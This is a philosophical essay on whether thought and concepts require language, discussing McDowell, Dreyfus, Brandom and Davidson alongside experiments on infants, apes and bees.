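McDowell's answer doesn't help with Ruth's infant nephew, who can't make claims about anything yet. In *Mind and World*, McDowell says that human beings are born mere animals and become thinkers by growing up in a language and a culture. As on Sellars's account, the child's first words come from training rather than from labelling facts he has already noticed. But the training works only because the child can already tell a ball from a spoon. McDowell can call this perceptual sensitivity rather than experience in the full sense, but he still needs it to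 explain much of what his opponents explain with nonconceptual content.

### Catching a frisbee

Dreyfus thought that McDowell had missed most of what people do. *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge* (Temple 2017) quotes him as saying that philosophers should try to explain our grasp of reality "from the ground up", beginning with the abilities that people share with infants and animals. Dreyfus argued that a beginner may follow rules, but an expert responds directly to the situation. A chess master, for example, can play well with only a few seconds for each move. Thinking can even destroy a skill. Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees, began to have trouble with the easy throw to first base, though he could still make difficult throws when he had no time to think. Dreyfus believed that Knoblauch had trouble with the easy throw because he had started to think about it.

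Dreyfus concluded that skilled action at its best doesn't involve concepts. McDowell answered that this follows only if using a concept means standing back and reflecting, and he had never claimed that it does. Before Knoblauch began having trouble with his throws, he knew that he was throwing to first base and could have said so. His case shows that thinking about how to move one's arm can interfere with moving it, but not that he had no idea what he was doing when he threw well.

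In a 2007 reply to Dreyfus, McDowell imagined a woman walking across a park who catches a frisbee that flies towards her. A dog might catch it just as skilfully, but the woman, unlike the dog, is acting on a concept of something to do, which is to catch *this*. McDowell says the difference may be only that, if asked why she caught it, she could answer that she had no particular reason and just felt like it.

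This is a convincing description of the woman, but it makes the requirement on action very weak. She can say what she did, although she may have no idea how she judged the frisbee's flight or when she began to close her fingers. McDowell accepts this, since he doesn't think each movement in a skilled action needs its own concept. So he and Dreyfus agree that she exercises most of the skill without thinking about it, but disagree about whether her ability to say what she is doing affects what kind of action it is.

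Dreyfus also asks for an explanation of how children acquire concepts. McDowell thinks that anyone who demands one has misunderstood *Mind and World*. Temple argues that neither philosopher can provide one as long as they assume that having concepts requires language. He proposes dropping that assumption and counting a creature's representations as concepts if the creature can recombine them systematically.

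### Is the requirement only for human beings?

McDowell has never held that animals are machines, and in *Mind and World* he says that they are sensitive to features of their surroundings. But he says they don't have experience of the kind that gives a thinker reasons. He thinks that having concepts changes what perception is, so people don't have the same perceptions as animals with concepts added on top.

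Longworth (2023), in *Review of Reason in Nature*, distinguishes three versions of the idea that reason transforms human perception. The weakest is that fully understanding human perception requires fully understanding human rationality. A stronger version is that particular features of rationality constrain the form of human perception, and the strongest is that some of the same principles govern both. McDowell's argument needs more than the weakest version, which allows that Ruth and a dog see a lead in much the same way and that only Ruth can then reason about it.

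In *Mind and World*, McDowell contrasted explaining behaviour by reasons with explaining it by natural laws, as if there were no other kinds of explanation. This made animals look more like machines than he intended. He has since corrected this, saying that there are other kinds and that an animal's purposes and awareness explain what it does in a way that resembles explanation by reasons. He thinks that only language users can step back from an inclination, and that this ability gives human action a kind of freedom. Language also brings reasons for believing things, some of which he thinks have no counterpart in an animal's life.

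If a dog can be aware of its lead without being able to describe it, McDowell's requirement applies only to the perceptions of creatures that can make claims, not to intentional states in general. As far as anyone knows, these creatures are all human. This restriction creates a difficulty for his original argument, which was that thoughts about the world must answer to experience to have any content. A dog that expects a walk when it hears its lead can be wrong, and it learns from false alarms. So either the dog's expectation has content because it answers to what the dog perceives, even though the dog has no concepts in McDowell's sense, or the dog doesn't expect anything in the sense the argument requires.

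McDowell prefers the second option. He says that words like "belief" and "knowledge" apply to animals, but without the implications they have when applied to people. He may be right that Ruth can ask whether she ought to expect something and that the dog can't. But the argument in *Mind and World* began from the requirement that thoughts be correct or incorrect, and the dog's expectation seems to meet that requirement even though the dog can't ask anything.

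Infants raise the same problem. In 1998, Judy DeLoache and colleagues reported that nine-month-old babies feel and rub objects shown in colour photographs, and sometimes try to pick them up. If a baby reaches for a pictured bottle because it looks real to him, he has got something wrong long before he could put any of it into words. But the babies may only be exploring the page.

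## Taking part in giving and asking for reasons: Brandom

Someone can train a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot has words for what it sees, unlike a baby who reaches for a pictured bottle, and it may be more reliable about colours than Ruth is. But few people would say that the parrot is claiming or thinking that something is red.

In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom compares the parrot with a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees, and even with a piece of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others. All three respond reliably to differences in their surroundings. Brandom thinks that saying the parrot doesn't understand its words is uninformative until someone explains what understanding is. On his account, the parrot doesn't understand "That's red" because it doesn't treat the claim as ruling out "That's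 green", following from "That's scarlet", or implying "That's coloured".

Brandom calls a content's place in such relations its inferential articulation. Inferentialism is the theory that content consists in this articulation. Ruth has the concept of red because she can tell, in practice, what follows from something's being red, what supports it and what it excludes. It follows that nobody can have only one concept. A language also couldn't consist entirely of reports of what people see, because a report expresses a concept only if the speaker can draw conclusions from it. Brandom takes all this from Sellars but drops Sellars's further demand that Ruth know that her own reports are reliable.

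The parrot example is persuasive partly because the trained parrot does nothing with "That's red" except say it. A wild parrot might use the difference between red and green to tell which fruit is ripe, flying to the red fruit and passing over the green. Brandom has to say either that this isn't inference or that inference isn't enough for having concepts.

### Doing without "if"

Brandom's condition is weaker than a requirement that people explain their inferences. Suppose Ruth hears rain and concludes that the streets will be wet. Many philosophers have thought that this inference is incomplete, and that she must also be relying on the premise "If it is raining, the streets will be wet". Sellars called this view a dogma. He and Brandom hold that the inference is good without that premise because of what "raining" and "wet" mean, and they call such inferences material. Similarly, someone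 who knows that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton can infer directly that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh.

A child who makes this inference shows that she grasps "west" and "east", and she needs no logical vocabulary to make it. Brandom questions whether crediting her with a hidden knowledge of logic would explain anything, since all she does is tell good inferences from bad ones. Demanding a further premise also leads to the regress in Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise.

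Words like "if" and "not" have a different function. They let people state relations between claims that they could previously only act on. Before he learns "if", Ruth's nephew can infer from rain that the streets are wet, and can be surprised when someone sets off in slippers. Once he can say "If it's raining, the streets are wet", people can discuss the inference itself, and someone can point out that the arcade stays dry. "Not" similarly lets him say that one claim excludes another. Brandom calls this making explicit what was implicit in practice.

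Brandom even explains formal logic in terms of material inference. An inference is good because of its logical form if it is materially good and remains so whatever words we substitute for its non-logical words. So people must be able to tell good inferences from bad ones before anyone can pick out those that are good because of their form.

For Brandom, a person can therefore have concepts without being able to state a single inference, but not without language. In *Articulating Reasons*, he treats using concepts as "an essentially linguistic affair" and adopts Sellars's principle that grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word. His requirement has two parts, which his critics have tried to separate. A state has conceptual content only if its bearer has a practical grasp of its inferential relations, and she can have that grasp only by taking part in a practice of giving and asking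 for reasons.

### Keeping score

Brandom describes this practice in terms of two statuses. When Ruth asserts something, she undertakes a *commitment*. She authorises others to use her claim as a premise and becomes responsible for justifying it if someone appropriately challenges it. She is *entitled* to the claim if she has a right to it, perhaps because she can support it or got it from someone reliable. In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, Brandom (2007) calls two claims *incompatible* if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. People can be committed to incompatible claims, and often are, but they can't be entitled to both.

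Commitment and entitlement also distinguish kinds of inference. If Ruth is committed to the claim that the shop closes at six, she is thereby committed to the claim that it closes before seven. If she sees the owner pulling down the shutters, she is entitled to conclude that he is closing, but not committed to it, since he may only be oiling them.

Each speaker keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled to, as players keep score in a game. Suppose Ruth tells her neighbour the shop is open until six. He answers that it now closes at half past five. She asks how he knows, he mentions the notice on the door, and she withdraws her claim.

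| What has just happened | The neighbour's score for Ruth | Ruth's score for the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth makes her claim | Committed to six o'clock, with no right to it that he can see | No commitment yet |
| The neighbour disagrees | Still committed to six o'clock | Committed to half past five, entitlement unclear |
| He mentions the notice | Still committed to six o'clock, and now owes an answer | Committed and entitled to half past five |
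| Ruth gives way | Committed to half past five, and entitled to it through him | Unchanged |

The neighbour can also hold Ruth to things she has never considered. While she maintains that the shop is open until six, he can count her as committed to the claim that he could buy bread there at a quarter to six. If she refused to give way, he would still count her as committed to six o'clock, and her belief would keep its content even though she had lost her entitlement to it. The belief she can't justify because she has forgotten who told her also keeps its content, so Brandom's requirement doesn't make every belief depend on a reason the believer can give.

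Brandom's account of scorekeeping also has to explain how beliefs are *about* things. The neighbour knows that the shop is the birthplace of Ruth's grandfather, but Ruth doesn't. He can say that she believes *that* the shop is open until six, which keeps to terms she would accept. Or he can say that she believes *of* her grandfather's birthplace that it is open until six. In the second report, he attributes the claim about opening hours to her but takes responsibility for the description of the building himself. Brandom thinks that when we say what a belief is about, we combine the believer's perspective with our own in this way.

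In *Brandom's Burdens*, Fodor and Lepore (2001) object that the second kind of report stays true under any correct description, whether or not the person making the report would accept that description. If the shop is the oldest building in the street, then Ruth believes of the oldest building in the street that it is open until six, even if her neighbour would deny that it is the oldest. Brandom could answer that the neighbour *ought* to accept the description. Fodor and Lepore reply that only God could meet that norm. But they also say that people ought to believe the truth, all else being equal, and that is another norm nobody has met.

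The norm does have to cover more than anyone has in mind. In *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, Brandom (2001) argues that people who apply a concept commit themselves to more than they think they do, much as someone who signs a contract is bound by clauses she hasn't read. Otherwise nobody could misrepresent anything. But a contract's clauses are written down, and Brandom acknowledges that it is a real question what determines the commitments that come with a concept, if neither people's conscious thoughts nor their dispositions do.

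### The leopard and the antelope

*Between Saying and Doing* (2008) distinguishes practical from discursive intentionality. Creatures show practical intentionality when they deal skilfully with things around them. A leopard stalking an antelope, for example, keeps low, changes course when the antelope moves, and stops when it bolts. The leopard's behaviour is directed at the antelope, even though the leopard makes no claims. Discursive intentionality belongs to creatures that make claims and apply concepts.

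This is a large concession, because if the leopard's stalking is about the antelope, then being able to give reasons is a condition only on conceptual content, not on intentionality in general. Someone who thinks that animals perceive and pursue things can accept that condition. Brandom says he is more interested in what separates concept users from other creatures than in what they have in common.

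Yet Brandom doesn't treat the two kinds as equals. Laurier, in *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, takes him to hold that non-conceptual intentionality is merely derivative, so that the leopard gets its intentionality, in some sense, from people who can talk about leopards. Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the Brutes*, reads him the same way and calls the phrase "discursive intentionality" a bit of a Trojan horse. The phrase seems to refer to creatures that can discuss their beliefs, but Brandom uses it for all creatures that *have* beliefs. He thinks these are the same creatures, but he still needs to show that they are.

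In *Intentionality and the Myths of the Given* (2014), Carl Sachs proposed two kinds of original intentionality. Discursive intentionality belongs to language and inference, while somatic intentionality belongs to bodily perception and action and has its own norms, found in a creature's habits. Sachs thought that Brandom's account of observation left the body out. He imagined lumps of iron that could reason. They would respond reliably to oxygen by rusting, and could apply their concepts to those responses. They would therefore seem to meet Brandom's conditions for observing oxygen without feeling or pursuing anything.

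In Syndicate's *Two Connected Philosophical Puzzles*, a symposium on the book, Ramirez defends Brandom by arguing that an observation report is a special sort of reliable response. People can make one only if they are looking the right way with their eyes open and are not too drunk, so Ramirez concludes that observers must already be able to do many things that animals can do and iron can't. This is true of human observers, but it seems less clear that Brandom's definition requires it, since iron that could reason might have its own conditions for reporting well, such as not being painted.

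Sachs also gave up his original proposal because, if somatic and discursive intentionality were separate capacities, every perceptual judgement would use one and then the other, as chessboxers alternate between chess and boxing. He now speaks of two *dimensions* of intentionality, one sentient and one sapient. He still thinks that the sentient dimension is real intentionality, not just a reliable response. His main evidence is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on great apes, which strip twigs to fish for termites and, according to Tomasello, can imagine the results of an action before trying it.

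Joseph Rouse, whom Sachs quotes, regards even very flexible animal behaviour as a simulacrum of conceptual understanding. He and Sachs disagree about whether an animal that can solve problems and correct its failures must thereby take things to be a certain way. More observations of apes may not settle this, since Rouse already accepts that the behaviour is flexible. Sachs adds that the answer matters for people with cognitive impairments who can't exchange reasons as others do. If only those who take part in this exchange have minds in the full sense, such people do not, which seems a serious drawback for a theory of content.

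### Griffin on inference without conversation

Griffin accepts much of inferentialism but thinks Brandom had no good reason to tie it to language. Brandom first says that propositions are what can serve as premises and conclusions. He then says that social practices of giving and asking for reasons *suffice* to give states propositional content. Griffin agrees, but objects that Brandom then treats these practices as *required*.

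Griffin points out that experienced hunters are often remarkably inarticulate when asked to explain what they are doing. This counts against a requirement that people be able to state their inferences, but not against Brandom's requirement, since the hunters can give reasons for plenty of other things. Griffin's remark about dogs is a stronger objection to Brandom. Although a dog's beliefs about rabbits may be limited because it can't make many of the inferences that people can, a creature surely doesn't need to reason with "all" and "some" to have a belief about where a rabbit is. Griffin notes that many people would struggle to meet that requirement.

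Some animals appear to make inferences even though nobody asks them for reasons. In a 2004 study that Griffin cites, Josep Call hid food in one of two cups and then shook the empty one, which made no sound. As a group, the apes tended to choose the other cup. Griffin admits that researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. Still, the natural description is that the apes inferred from the silence of one cup that the food was in the other.

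Brandom can reply that creatures are not just disposed to make inferences but can get them right or wrong. If an ape did the opposite tomorrow, that would only be another disposition, unless the ape had violated some standard. Whether the ape finds food can't be that standard, because good reasoning can lead to an empty cup if someone has tampered with the evidence, and bad reasoning can lead to a full one. A community that treats some inferences as mistakes seems to supply the standard.

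But it is unclear that a community can supply standards of correct inference. A whole village might endorse the inference from a red sky in the morning to a death before nightfall, and the inference would still be bad. Brandom agrees that correctness goes beyond what anyone is disposed to accept. So the village's approval doesn't make its inferences good, any more than an ape's habits make the ape's inferences good, and an argument is still needed to show that a solitary creature could have no standards at all. Brandom calls the attempt to ground such standards in biological function promising, though he doesn't adopt it. Griffin suspects that Brandom wrongly infers what it takes to be *in* a state from what it takes to *ascribe* it.

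Griffin also questions whether only speakers keep score. He describes a study in which James Gould trained honeybees to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. When these bees danced in the hive, they recruited no others, but they recruited plenty after the platform was towed to the far shore. To Gould, the most obvious interpretation was that the bees in the hive knew where the lake was and didn't believe there was food in it. In Brandom's terms, they would have attributed a commitment to the dancers without undertaking it themselves. Griffin doesn't rely on this study for his argument, and its interpretation has since been challenged. In 2008 Margaret Wray and colleagues reported that honeybees do not reject dances for such implausible places.

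### Brown cows

Griffin leaves the link between content and inference in place. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, attack the link itself. People can understand sentences they have never heard before, and the usual explanation is that language is compositional, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. Now suppose Ruth thinks that brown cows are dangerous, although she isn't afraid of cows in general or of brown things in general. She will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but from neither word alone. So:

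1. The meaning of "brown cow" is fixed by the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and the way they combine.
2. The inferential role of "brown cow" is not fixed by the inferential roles of "brown" and "cow" and the way they combine.
3. So the meaning of a phrase is not its inferential role.

Replacing inferences with probabilities doesn't help. Most cows and most brown things could be harmless even if nearly all of the few brown cows were fierce.

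An inferentialist might count only the inferences that hold because of what the words mean. "Cow" implies "animal", and this inference does carry over from the word to the phrase, since "brown cow" implies "brown animal". But this proposal relies on a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which most inferentialists follow Quine in rejecting. Fodor and Lepore observe that Brandom has a further reason to avoid the distinction. He wants to explain meaning by inference, so he can't use meaning to select the inferences.

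His theory instead concerns the inferences people *ought* to make. If Ruth is wrong about brown cows, her inference isn't part of what "brown cow" means. But suppose the gene for a brown coat really does make cows bad-tempered. Brandom says that the inference from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon" helps to determine the content of "lightning", and this inference is good because of how storms work. It is hard to see how he could count that inference but exclude the one from "brown cow" to "bad-tempered".

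Fodor and Lepore conclude that if grasping a concept meant mastering every good inference involving it, only God would have any concepts. Brandom accepts that people grasp concepts to different degrees. A metallurgist has mastered inferences about tellurium that Brandom can only approximate. Brandom can say that they share the concept because the same norms bind them both, whatever each knows. But this assumes that we can tell which norms belong to the concept, and Fodor and Lepore think it only replaces one unanswered question with another. It would be more natural to say that the metallurgist knows more about tellurium.

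They press the point in *Brandom Beleaguered* (2007), where they quote Brandom as accepting that every new law changes people's concepts. They reply that whoever discovered the specific gravity of water discovered something about *water*, not about some new thing that the discovery had put in its place. I think this is their most telling objection, because it concerns what a thought is about, which the theory was supposed to explain.

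McCullagh offers inferentialists a way around the argument about brown cows. Fodor and Lepore assume that the meanings of all phrases must be built up from the meanings of single words. But a language would still be learnable if they were built up from any finite set of facts about meaning, and the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" could be one of those facts. In such a language, however, someone who knew what "brown" and "cow" meant, and how adjectives work, might still not know what a brown cow was.

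None of this shows that the parrot has the concept of red. Fodor and Lepore's argument, if it succeeds, refutes the view that content *consists in* inferential role. Brandom distinguishes this view from weak inferentialism, the claim that a sentence would mean something different if all its inferential connections were different, which he thinks nobody should dispute. But weak inferentialism is about sentences and doesn't require a thinker to be able to follow any of these connections. A requirement on thinkers needs the further premise that nobody can have a thought without some mastery of what follows from it. The parrot example makes this premise plausible, but Fodor and Lepore would deny that the mastery explains what the thought is about.

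### Entering and leaving the game

Most philosophers who explain concepts as abilities think that having the concept of a dog involves being able to reason about dogs and to recognise them in good light. Fodor and Lepore complain that in Brandom's theory the ability to recognise things "more or less drops out". That would be a serious omission, because someone could know that scarlet things are red and that red things aren't green without knowing which things are scarlet, red or green.

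Brandom answers that only what he calls hyperinferentialism, which explains content entirely by relations among sentences, leaves recognition out. He thinks that theory works for logical words like "and" but is extremely implausible for "red". On his own theory, strong inferentialism, the proper circumstances for using "red" include seeing red things, and the consequences of using it include actions. In a culture where white is the colour of death, people might shun anything they see to be white. By using their word for white, they would endorse this link between what they see and what they do. On this account the parrot has half of what it needs, because it says "red" in the right circumstances but nothing follows from its saying so.

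This answers the complaint, though it uses "inferential" broadly. Brandom agrees that Ruth doesn't infer that the scarf is red when she sees it. He applies "inferential" to the connection between the circumstances in which she may use the word "red" and what she commits herself to by using it. If such a connection can link seeing white to stepping back, it seems that one can also link a leopard's seeing an antelope to its crouching, and again only the social practice excludes the leopard.

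The social practice must also be something a child can join. Fodor and Lepore argue that if original intentionality belongs to public language, we should be able to describe how a child learns a first language without mentioning anything he believes, notices or tries to do. They know of no philosopher who has done this. Their description of Brandom isn't quite fair, since he denies that either language or belief comes first and holds that we can't make sense of asserting or believing without the other. But Ruth's nephew still has to go from having neither language nor beliefs to having both.

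Practical intentionality would help here. The boy can follow his aunt's gaze to a ball, reach for it and be put out when she gives him a spoon, and she can begin to correct his words because he is already attending to the right thing. But her corrections work only if he really is attending to the ball, whether or not adults describe him that way. Scorekeeping may also depend on such states. If treating someone as committed always meant *thinking* that she was committed, the scorekeeper would need concepts before there was a practice that could supply them, and a regress like that of interpretation would begin. Laurier therefore proposes that scorekeepers' attitudes to one another are intentional but have no conceptual content. He thinks Brandom could accept this and still call such intentionality derivative, but it is difficult to see what it would derive from if people must have it before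 they can give one another reasons.

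## Having the concept of belief: Davidson

On Laurier's version of Brandom's theory, people can keep score of one another's commitments before they have any concepts. Davidson asked for more. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that nobody can believe anything without having the concept of a belief, and that only creatures with a language have that concept. His argument runs as follows:

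1. A creature has propositional attitudes only if it has beliefs.
2. It has one belief only if it has a large network of them.
3. It has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
4. It has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
5. So only creatures with a language have propositional attitudes.

Davidson uses the claim about networks to argue that believers need the concept of belief, though the conclusion would follow without that claim. For him, having a language means being able to express many thoughts and, above all, to interpret what others say and think. On his view, Ruth may have some thoughts she can't put into words, provided she can talk about plenty of other things. She also doesn't have to be aware of every belief she has.

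### Barking up the wrong tree

Norman Malcolm told a story in "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972–3) to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this. It rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm said anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost surely be right.

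Davidson asks how the dog thinks of the oak, which happens to be the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? It is hard to know what would count as an answer. With people, it matters how the belief describes its object. Ruth believes that the shop closes at six but not that her grandfather's birthplace does, even though the shop is his birthplace. If such differences don't apply to the dog, Davidson doubts that it has a belief at all.

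We might avoid choosing a description by saying that the dog thinks, *of* that oak, that the cat went up it. Davidson answers that the dog must still be able to pick the oak out somehow. If it does so by thinking of the oak as a tree, it needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. There is no fixed list, but without many such beliefs we would have no reason to say that the dog's belief was about a tree.

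This is a good reason not to credit the dog with our concept of a tree. But the dog can pick out the oak by sight and smell, and some descriptions of its thought fit its behaviour better than others. If it searches whichever tree smells of cat, old or young, "the oldest tree in sight" is a bad description of what it has in mind. "That tall thing the cat goes up" is better, though perhaps no English phrase is exactly right. In "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000), Hans-Johann Glock argued that such considerations limit what animals can think but don't prevent them from having simple thoughts. A simple belief may need only a small network of other beliefs.

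Davidson himself says that these considerations suggest only that there can't be *much* thought without language. Roskies explains in *Davidson on Believers* why they can't establish more. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, we can't conclude that beliefs require language unless nothing except language has definite content. People's beliefs aren't always definite either. Ruth may believe that the shop closes at six without ever having considered whether this means that the owner locks the door then or that he stops serving. Roskies adds that even if thinking requires something like a language, it might be an internal one, as Fodor believes, and a dog could have that without being able to talk.

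The dog may still have no beliefs, even though attributing beliefs to animals helps us predict what they will do. Davidson imagines someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains a missile's movements by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. This person might be justified, but he would be wrong. Davidson admits that animals behave in much more varied ways than missiles, and that we often have no better explanation of what they do. One could therefore defend him by reading him as a sceptic who holds only that nobody can confirm that a dog has beliefs. Some of his remarks fit this reading, but he also states the thesis that a creature *cannot* have a thought without language. To support that thesis, he needs the part of his argument about the concept of belief.

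### The missing coin

Malcolm thought that a dog could believe the cat was up the tree, but that only a language user could be aware of believing it. Davidson thought that a creature without the concept of belief couldn't believe anything.

Davidson's argument for this depends on surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and finds no coin. A creature without beliefs could be startled but not surprised, because surprise requires having believed something else. To be surprised, he must also be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, not just lose his belief about the coin. This awareness involves believing that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson then claims that any single belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that anyone with such a stock must be open to surprises of this kind.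 If so, every believer has the concept of belief, and with it the idea of a world that may not be as she believes it to be.

The weak point is the claim that every believer is open to such surprises. If losing a belief is different from noticing that it was false, there could be a creature that often changes its mind but never notices that it has. Searle described one in "Animal Minds" (1994). His dog barks up a tree because it saw the cat go up. When it sees the cat run into the neighbour's yard, it stops barking and runs there too. Searle says that the dog has corrected its belief. To do this it must be able to distinguish the cat's being up the tree from the cat's being in the yard, but this is a difference in where the cat is, and the dog needn't think about beliefs at all. (To explain how the dog thinks of the tree, Searle can again appeal to consciousness, which he has no doubt that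 dogs have.)

Davidson says that a creature may learn, and change its behaviour in ways that keep it alive, without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true. In a 1997 paper he compared toilet training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, since neither masters a concept. This is fair, but Searle said that his dog didn't need to master the concept of belief, not that it had. In 2002 David Beisecker also questioned how much Davidson relies on this concept. A creature that revises its expectations when they fail may have a primitive awareness of error without any concept of error. Tyler Burge thinks that requirements like Davidson's confuse representing the world with being able to represent what makes such representation possible.

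Davidson discusses an imaginary case that Donald Weiss had used against Malcolm. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. He has learned to soften metal in a fire and hammer it into shape, but one day he finds a shiny metal that stays hard. He tries again, paces about, and then sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds in hammering the metal. Davidson objects that Weiss's description begs the question, but he agrees that if Arthur is surprised, then Arthur has thoughts about his own beliefs. Since Davidson thinks such thoughts require language, he has to deny that Arthur is surprised, which makes it hard to say what Arthur was doing for those fifteen minutes.

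### Three meanings of "the concept of belief"

The argument is easier to assess once we know how much someone has to understand in order to have the concept of belief. Roskies distinguishes three possibilities:

- A *robust* concept includes understanding that other people can have false beliefs, and how they might come to have them.
- A *deflationary* concept requires only a grasp of objective truth, in the sense of understanding that the world may not be as one takes it to be.
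- An *intermediate* concept is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, perhaps without a full understanding of false beliefs.

Psychologists test for the robust concept with false-belief tasks. In the task that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out playing. Children who hear the story have to point to where Maxi will look for it. No child aged three to four answered correctly in both of the stories they heard, but 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine did. In 2001 Henry Wellman and colleagues combined 178 such studies and found that children aged two and a half answered wrongly more than 80 per cent of the time, while those aged three years and eight months were right about half the time.

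Two-year-olds nevertheless say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". Roskies thinks they clearly have beliefs and desires, so having beliefs doesn't require the robust concept. She also mentions Kristin Andrews's argument that autistic people are counterexamples to Davidson's view. In a 1985 study by Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 16 of 20 autistic children failed a similar task, although they could talk and were almost twelve on average. Many autistic people do pass such tests, but those who fail surely have beliefs too.

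A study of deaf adults in Nicaragua supports one of Davidson's premises and counts against another. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first people to use a new sign language, who had few signs for thinking and knowing, did badly on a false-belief task that required very little language. When tested again two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better, which suggests that a full understanding of belief does depend on language. But these adults had ordinary working lives and surely believed many things before they learned the signs.

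### Testing infants

A child may understand what Maxi believes and still give the wrong answer, because she finds it hard not to point to where the chocolate really is. Psychologists have therefore tried to test younger children without asking them anything. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported a study of 56 infants aged fifteen months. The infants watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes. In one condition, the toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the empty one, as if they expected her to look where she had left it.

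In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues measured where two-year-olds looked before a person reached for a hidden object. Of the 20 children whose results they analysed, 17 looked first at the place where the person should falsely believe the object to be. Later attempts to repeat this study had mixed results. In 2021 two of the original researchers joined a new attempt, led by Dora Kampis, with 160 children and the original videos. Only about half the children looked at the correct place, even when they only had to predict where a person with no false belief would reach. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method couldn't show whether young children understand false beliefs. Other tests of infants have also proved difficult to repeat.

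Roskies argues that Davidson is wrong whether or not infants understand false beliefs. If they do, the robust concept doesn't require language. If children don't understand false beliefs until about four, they have beliefs before they have the concept. The failed replications don't affect the second half of this dilemma. But perhaps three-year-olds have acquired the concept by learning to talk and fail the tests for some other reason, such as trouble holding back a wrong answer. In that case the results from children would refute neither of Davidson's premises. It is harder for Davidson to explain the results from the Nicaraguan signers in this way, since adults don't usually have that trouble.

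Roskies thinks Davidson had the deflationary concept in mind, since he explains the concept of belief through objective truth and surprise. She cites an experiment in which Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then added a second toy. When Wynn lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes this to show that infants can be surprised and have some grasp of the difference between what they expected and what is really there. Some laboratories have failed to replicate Wynn's result, but a 2017 meta-analysis supported it.

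Even if the results are reliable, looking longer at one toy may show only that the infant has registered a mismatch. For Davidson, surprise also requires the belief that an earlier belief was false. Looking times are no direct evidence of that belief, so he can reject Roskies's interpretation. But if surprise requires a belief about a belief, it is no longer obvious that every creature with beliefs can be surprised. The infants in Wynn's experiment seem to have expected two toys, whether or not they thought about their expectation afterwards.

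### What apes expect of one another

Brian Hare and colleagues published an experiment in 2000 that bears on the intermediate concept. A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across a room containing two pieces of food, one hidden from the dominant animal by a barrier. The low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for the hidden piece. Another laboratory failed to find this preference, but in 2007 Juliane Bräuer and colleagues found it again under more competitive conditions. Roskies regards such studies as evidence that animals without language can attribute some mental states to others, but when she wrote her paper there was no compelling evidence that they attribute *beliefs*.

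In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues reported that apes seem to anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a film in which a man saw someone in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, King Kong ran off. When the man came back to hit King Kong with a stick, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he had last seen King Kong. In a second experiment with a hidden stone, 17 of 22 did the equivalent. The first result could easily be due to chance, but the second probably isn't.

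The apes might have been relying on a simple rule, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried to exclude some simpler explanations in 2019. Some apes learned that a barrier was opaque, while others learned that an identical-looking barrier was transparent from close up. All the apes then watched the same film of a man standing behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque expected him to look in the old place. So the apes seem to have used their own experience to work out what the man could see. The result is still compatible with a rule about where people last saw things, and the method resembles the one that later failed with two-year-olds.

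If apes do attribute beliefs, they have at least an intermediate concept of belief without language. If they don't, then perhaps only language users have that concept, but Roskies points out that Davidson gives no reason why a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to others to have its own. She concludes that his argument is persuasive only if it uses "concept of belief" in two different senses, which would make it invalid. It is plausible that believers need a concept of belief in the deflationary sense, and that a robust concept requires language.

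### Two creatures and an object

Davidson thinks that people who talk to one another must share the idea of an objective world, but he admits at the end of "Rational Animals" that he can't show this is the only way to get the idea. Instead, he offers an analogy. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell in which direction an object lay but not how far away it was. Since he can move, he can take its bearings from two places and use the base line between them to work out the distance. In the same way, two creatures who respond to the same object and to each other can get the idea of how things are objectively, with language as the base line between them.

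Roskies asks why the base line must be language and not some other kind of interaction. A dog and its owner, for instance, can both attend to a ball and respond to each other's movements. She also objects that people can't triangulate with someone unless they already regard that person as part of the world outside them. This second objection seems less serious, because a baby can respond to his mother and to what she is looking at without having thought about whether she is part of an external world. But that reply implies that a good deal of triangulation takes place before language.

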